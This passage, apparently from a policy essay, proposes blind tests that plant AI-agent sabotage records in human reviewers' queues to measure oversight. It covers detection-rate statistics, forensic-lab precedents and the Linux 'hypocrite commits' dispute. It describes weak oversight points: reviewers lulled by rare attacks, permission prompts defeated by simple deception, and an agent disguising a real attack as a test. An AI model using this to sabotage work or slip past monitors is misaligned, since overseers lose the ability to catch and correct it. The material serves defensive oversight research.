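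These shortcuts save time when an agent makes ordinary mistakes, although some programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed silent defects even when the checks passed. The shortcuts are much weaker against sabotage, because the agent often writes the plan, the summary and some of the tests itself.

Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the developers caught. The 17 developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so practice elsewhere may differ. Anthropic describes something similar among its own staff. Its coding agent usually asks permission before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed, and the company judged this check weak even against simple deception. It suggests this is probably because such reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, so users become less cautious.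 This explanation matches the prevalence effect, but Anthropic does not present it as a measurement. Most users had also switched to approving code changes automatically, so those changes got no human review whose performance a declared test could overstate.

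## How to design unannounced tests of oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies instruct agents to subvert research in a copy of the working environment, then publish the share of subversive actions that oversight detects. It notes that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight a company achieves in real work. A company would have to put attacks into its reviewers' ordinary queue to measure that. To explain why results from the experiment and the real queue differ, it would also have to vary reviewers' knowledge and the frequency of attacks separately.

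The design below is a new proposal, as are the steps for running it, except where they name a source.

### Four conditions

Suppose a company has 25 reviewers who each check 20 records a day, or about 10,000 a month together. A test team prepares records of attacks and pairs each with a harmless record of the same task. Reviewers judge these records in their normal queue, with the usual tools and deadlines, under four conditions.

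| | Frequent attacks | Rare attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Reviewers know that the company is testing them and that one record in ten contains an attack | Reviewers know that the company is testing them and that one record in 1,000 contains an attack |
| Blind | One record in ten contains an attack, and reviewers get no notice | One record in 1,000 contains an attack, and reviewers get no notice |

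To illustrate the comparisons with invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 80% of attacks in the declared test when attacks are frequent and 70% when they are rare. In the blind conditions, they catch 75% of frequent attacks and 60% of rare ones.

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and frequent (80%), blind and rare (60%) | 20 points | How far a declared test with frequent attacks overstates routine performance |
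| Declared and rare (70%), blind and rare (60%) | 10 points | The effect of notice when attacks are rare |
| Blind and frequent (75%), blind and rare (60%) | 15 points | The effect of rarity on reviewers without notice |
| Effect of notice when attacks are rare (10 points) and frequent (5 points) | 5 points | Whether notice matters more when attacks are rare |

The company should decide at random which reviewer gets which record and under which condition. Each attack should appear in all four conditions, with different reviewers, so that an unusually easy attack raises the detection rate equally in each. Nobody should see two records of the same task. Shenoy and colleagues followed the same rule, and they did not pay auditors for successful detection. Not paying would suit this experiment too, because a bonus that reviewers expect only in a declared test would give them an incentive in addition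 to the notice.

Colleagues talk, so the company should give everyone on a team the same notice and choose at random which teams to notify each month. Reviewers must know from the start that tests may also occur in months without an announcement. Otherwise they might relax in those months, and the experiment would exaggerate the effect of notice. An announcement could also keep a team more alert the following month, which would hide part of the effect, so it would help to leave a gap between a team's notified and unnotified months.

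The blind condition with frequent attacks is the hardest to run, because reviewers who found two attacks a day would probably become suspicious. The company could limit this condition to two days per reviewer, at staggered times, or leave it out. The other three conditions would still show how much of the 20-point gap is due to rarity (80% compared with 70%) and how much is due to notice (70% compared with 60%).

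These difficulties don't arise with AI monitors if they score each record separately. The company could have a monitor score the same records under different labels, as suggested earlier, and vary the stated attack rate.

### How many attacks the experiment needs

The number of attacks depends on the size of the difference the company wants to detect. For two detection rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number needed in each condition is

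n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 82 attacks per condition.

At 10,000 reviews a month and one inserted attack per 1,000, reviewers see ten attacks a month, so the blind condition with rare attacks takes just over eight months to reach 82 attacks. The declared condition with frequent attacks takes less than two days, because 82 attacks fit into 820 records, or about 33 records per reviewer.

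| Detection rates to compare | Attacks per condition | Time for one condition at ten attacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 | 2.3 months |
| 88% and 70%, as in the Boston mammogram study | 80 | 8 months |
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 8.2 months |
| 80% and 70% | 294 | 2.5 years |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 | 9 years |

In the invented example, the company could measure the 20-point gap within a year, but explaining it would take much longer. To measure the 10-point effect of notice, the company would need 356 attacks in each of the two conditions with rare attacks, which would take about six years to insert. To show that notice matters 5 points more when attacks are rare, it would need about 2,500 attacks in each of the four conditions. With human reviewers, most companies could measure only the total gap.

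These figures also hold only if the verdicts are independent. If a few careless reviewers handle many of the attacks, or the team reuses the same few attacks, the company will need more verdicts.

Inserting attacks more often would save time but make them less rare. This is a serious problem where staff review few transcripts. At Anthropic, staff reportedly read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. With one insertion per 1,000 transcripts read, 82 verdicts would take more than 30 years. Houston's forensic laboratory aims for blind tests to make up 5% of its casework. At that share, 82 verdicts would take about eight months, but staff would see two or three attacks a week and might detect a much higher proportion of them than of attacks that appeared once a year.

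A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If reviewers miss a share m of attacks, the chance that they catch n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. After 82 attacks without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. After a single month of ten attacks, it could be as high as about 26% (3/n is slightly too high for so few attacks). At that rate, showing that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of attacks would take about 300 catches in a row, or two and a half years. ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing* (2019), a framework for forensic laboratories in Australia and New Zealand, warns against claiming 100% accuracy from a few error-free tests.

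### Who knows, and how a case enters the queue

The test team should work outside the reviewers' chain of command, as Houston's does. ANZPAA advises against letting a section run its own tests, partly because colleagues would be much more likely to find out about them. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) draws on a meeting with managers from seven forensic laboratory systems and with Houston's staff. It recommends that as few people as possible know which cases are tests, and that the case-tracking system mark test cases so that only quality staff can see the mark.

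Even one insider who knows about a blind test can cause problems. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes 21 tests that Dutch police submitted to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases. Three of the institute's firearms examiners had helped plan an earlier round, but only one helped plan this round. He tried to avoid the type of case used in the tests, but a colleague asked him for a second opinion on one of them, and he suspected it was a test.

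At an AI company, the test team would also need a contact on the security team and an engineer who can keep planted code out of real systems. The company's AI agents must have no access to the list of test cases, because an agent that could add its own work to the list could disguise a real attack as a test.

ANZPAA recommends rotating the police officers who submit test cases, so that examiners don't learn to suspect a particular station. In the Dutch programme, eight of the tests appeared to come from Caribbean islands, which had little contact with the laboratory. One of the islands normally pays for each case, so the organisers prepared a mock invoice, which laboratory staff approved without knowing about the test. Examiners took seven of the tests for real cases because of where they seemed to come from.

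The test team can insert an attack at either of two points. Adding it to the stream that the AI monitor reads tests the whole chain, but fewer attacks reach a human reviewer. If the team inserts ten attacks a month, the monitor flags 80% of them and filters keep half of the flags, only four a month would reach a reviewer, so collecting 82 human verdicts would take more than 20 months. The team could instead put an attack directly into the reviewers' queue, with the kind of alert the monitor would have produced. This takes less time but leaves the monitor untested. A company could use both routes to obtain the figures that GovAI recommends publishing.

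### Making cases look ordinary

ANZPAA suggests copying an old case and changing the details. It advises against dramatic scenarios, because examiners would wonder why the case wasn't in the news. The test team at an AI company could likewise start from a finished task and keep the original record's length, tools and dead ends. An employee would have to agree to appear as the person who requested the work and to answer reviewers' questions.

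Before using a case, the team should show it beside a real record to colleagues who aren't reviewers and ask which is the test. If they choose correctly much more than half the time, the case needs more work. The set should also include some difficult attacks, as ANZPAA recommends for forensic cases, because a set of only obvious attacks would produce a high detection rate under any condition.

Each attack needs a harmless control inserted by the same route, to show whether reviewers react to the attack or to signs that somebody prepared the record. If reviewers flagged 2% of ordinary records but 20% of controls, that would mean inserted records look suspicious even without an attack. The controls aren't needed to estimate the false-alarm rate, because almost all ordinary records are harmless and the share of them that reviewers flag already gives a good estimate.

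Some reviewers will recognise tests anyway, and the company has to find out how often. Asking only about inserted cases would reveal which ones they were, so the Dutch programme used the same questionnaire for every case to ask examiners whether they thought the case was a test and why.

| Examiner's answer | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Believed it was a test | 3 | 8 |
| Believed it was a real case | 7 | 382 |
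| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

Examiners were about 14 times as likely to suspect that a case was a test when it was one than when it was real, but only 3 of their 11 suspicions were correct. All three tests they recognised contained cartridges from different guns of the same type, which is rare in real cases.

Reviewers could answer a one-click version of the question after submitting a final verdict. Asking it about every record would keep reminding them of the programme, but doing so for only a tenth of the records would yield about eight answers from 82 attacks.

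The company shouldn't just drop the attacks that reviewers recognised as tests, because the most careful reviewers may recognise the most. Suppose reviewers flag 60 of 82 attacks (73%), including 12 that they recognised. Without those 12, the detection rate is 48 of 70, or 69%. If reviewers would have missed all 12 had they thought they were ordinary work, the rate is 48 of 82, or 59%. Publishing all three figures would show how much the result depends on recognition.

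### Keeping planted attacks harmless

An inserted attack must not be able to do damage even if everyone approves it. This is easiest when reviewers read records of finished work, because the test team can insert a record without running anything. If approval would normally put code into use, the team needs an automatic block that keeps the approved attack out of the real codebase, and must check that the block works before adding the attack to the queue.

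The planted results must also stay out of research conclusions, training data and incident statistics. Forensic laboratories face a similar problem with fingerprints and DNA profiles from test cases. According to Mejia and colleagues, Houston keeps its dummy profiles out of state and national databases. An AI company could set its system to withdraw each test case on a fixed date, even if nobody has reviewed it.

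### When a reviewer raises the alarm

Reviewers should escalate every suspicious record the same way, even if they believe it is a test. A duty officer in the security team then checks the alert against the list of test cases. The list contains a digital fingerprint for each case, a short code computed from the record that changes if the record changes at all, so a real attack that only resembles a test would not match.

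If the record matches, the officer ends the test without telling the reviewer. If it doesn't match, or the officer can't complete the check within a few minutes, the security team treats the alarm as real. Either way, the reviewer gets the same acknowledgement and routine questions. Without those questions, reviewers would soon learn that silence after an alarm means a test.

This procedure tests the reviewer but not the people who respond to the alarm. To test them too, the company could occasionally let a test continue, supervised by a senior manager who can stop it before anyone shuts down a real system.

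During the experiment, the company should withhold the results from reviewers, because feedback on one case can change how readily they flag the next. In a permanent programme, it could debrief reviewers every few months, show them the attacks they caught and missed, and stop using those attacks. The drawback is that a reviewer with a serious blind spot would keep it until the next debriefing. If the team discovers that a reviewer is approving records without opening them, it should step in immediately.

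### If reviewers know the programme exists

The main objection to such a programme is that reviewers who know about it become more alert, so it no longer measures how they would perform without it. Forensic experience partly supports this. For example, Hundl and colleagues observed heightened alertness in Houston. ANZPAA considers it ethically necessary to tell staff that blind tests are taking place, and expects that knowing this may improve their performance.

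Kerkhoff and colleagues call their tests "part-declared" because examiners knew that an unknown number could arrive from any source over an undisclosed period. All 53 of the examiners' conclusions were correct, but the study can't show whether they would have done as well without that warning.

If the programme is permanent, the extra alertness also applies to real attacks, so it is part of the company's oversight. To find out how well that oversight works, the company doesn't need to know how well it would work without the programme.

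This reply fails if the company stops the tests, or runs them much less often, but still cites the old detection rate. It also fails if the company applies the rate to staff outside the programme, such as developers who approve their own agents' code. Even within the programme, reviewers may recognise the inserted attacks and take extra care only with those. They may also become alert only to the kinds of attack the test team uses, as happened with the letters in Becker's probe trials. In both cases, the measured rate would be higher than the rate for real attacks.

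The company could measure how much the programme itself contributes to detection by inserting attacks at different rates in different teams, for example one per 1,000 records in some and one per 5,000 in others. If detection were much lower in the teams with fewer insertions, the programme would account for much of the detection. At these rates, however, the comparison would take years.

For a quicker check, the company could compare the review software's logs from before and after it announces the programme. The logs may show how long reviewers spend on each record, how many files they open and how often they raise a flag. With 10,000 reviews a month, even a small change would be visible. If reading time jumped after the announcement and gradually returned to its earlier level over three months, the company should start counting detections in the fourth month. Longer reading doesn't prove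 better detection, but no change would make the objection less convincing.

### Consent and the Linux patches

A company could avoid the alertness problem by not telling reviewers about the test. Researchers at the University of Minnesota took a similar approach with the developers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

In August 2020, the researchers sent Linux kernel maintainers deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) for a study of what they called "hypocrite commits". The maintainers hadn't consented, and the Linux Technical Advisory Board's report, quoted by Machek (2021) on the kernel's mailing list, states that the researchers used false identities. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, and reports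 that none got past review.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, after the university's researchers sent five more patches. The university maintains that they sent these in good faith but accepts that the quality was poor. Maintainers no longer trusted the researchers. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the kernel community banned the university from contributing, and the university suspended the research.

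Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board then had to re-review 435 code contributions linked to the university. That is 145 for each of the three flawed patches. According to a reader's comment below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers helped. The researchers later apologised, but a maintainer quoted by It's FOSS replied that the university would have to take specific actions before it could work to regain the community's trust.

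The study used only three flawed patches, too few to provide a useful detection rate. Even if maintainers had spotted all three, their true miss rate could have been as high as 63%.

Some of LWN's readers thought the outrage was excessive. One said that employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each person first. Another replied that a senior manager authorises such exercises and that employees have usually accepted terms allowing security monitoring. The Linux maintainers had not agreed to any such terms, and many of the people who lost time had no connection with the experiment.

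The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission and told maintainers that unmarked tests might arrive during the following year. A leader who knew about the flawed patches could have blocked them after the review. General notice would have made the tests somewhat less surprising, but Houston's analysts recognised only about 6% of its blind tests even though they knew about the programme.

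A company has the authority to test its own reviewers, but employees who depend on the job may not feel free to refuse. Reviewers should therefore learn about the tests before they take the role and be able to move to other work without penalty. The company should publish results for teams, not individuals, and promise not to punish honest misses. It should say in advance that this promise doesn't cover reviewers who approve work without reading it. Mejia and colleagues consider blind tests one of the few ways to detect deliberate misconduct, so the tests are likely to raise the question of how to treat it.

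People may object to being tested without notice less than managers fear. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that they held no particularly strong beliefs about blind tests. Examiners whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them significantly more positively than the rest did. Experience may have reassured these examiners, but laboratories with willing staff may also be more likely to adopt blind tests.

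### Cost and resistance

Blind tests remain uncommon in forensic science. Mejia and colleagues report that 98% of American forensic laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test in 2014, but only 10% ran blind ones, down from more than 20% in 2002. The share was 39% among federal laboratories and 5% to 8% among state, county and municipal ones.

Cost is one reason. Houston's chief executive estimated that the laboratory spends as much on blind tests as on declared ones, and it has to pay for both. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies cost much less in most sections. In 2018, the laboratory spent $28,901 on materials for blind toxicology tests but nothing on those for firearms tests, because staff used guns they already had.

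Reviewing ten attacks and ten controls a month would add only 0.2% to an AI company's workload if it already reviewed 10,000 records a month. Preparing the attacks would take more work if they involved whole research projects like those in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, each of which could take up to two weeks. The company could prepare fewer attacks by giving each one to several reviewers, as that study did. With four reviewers per attack, 21 attacks would supply 84 verdicts, but preparing them could still take one person most of a year. Smaller coding tasks would take less time.

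Fear of the results may be harder to overcome. Forensic examiners have traditionally claimed error rates of zero, and courts can compel laboratories to disclose their test results. A laboratory director who starts looking for mistakes therefore takes a risk. The managers who met with Mejia and colleagues agreed that a programme needs active support from someone near the top of the organisation. An AI company whose reviewers caught only 60% of planted attacks would also have a reason not to disclose the result.

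The Dutch researchers dealt with this temptation by announcing their study in a journal beforehand and committing to publish whatever they found. An AI company could make the same commitment and give an outside auditor the list of test cases before the first one enters the queue, so the company couldn't later leave out the attacks its reviewers missed.
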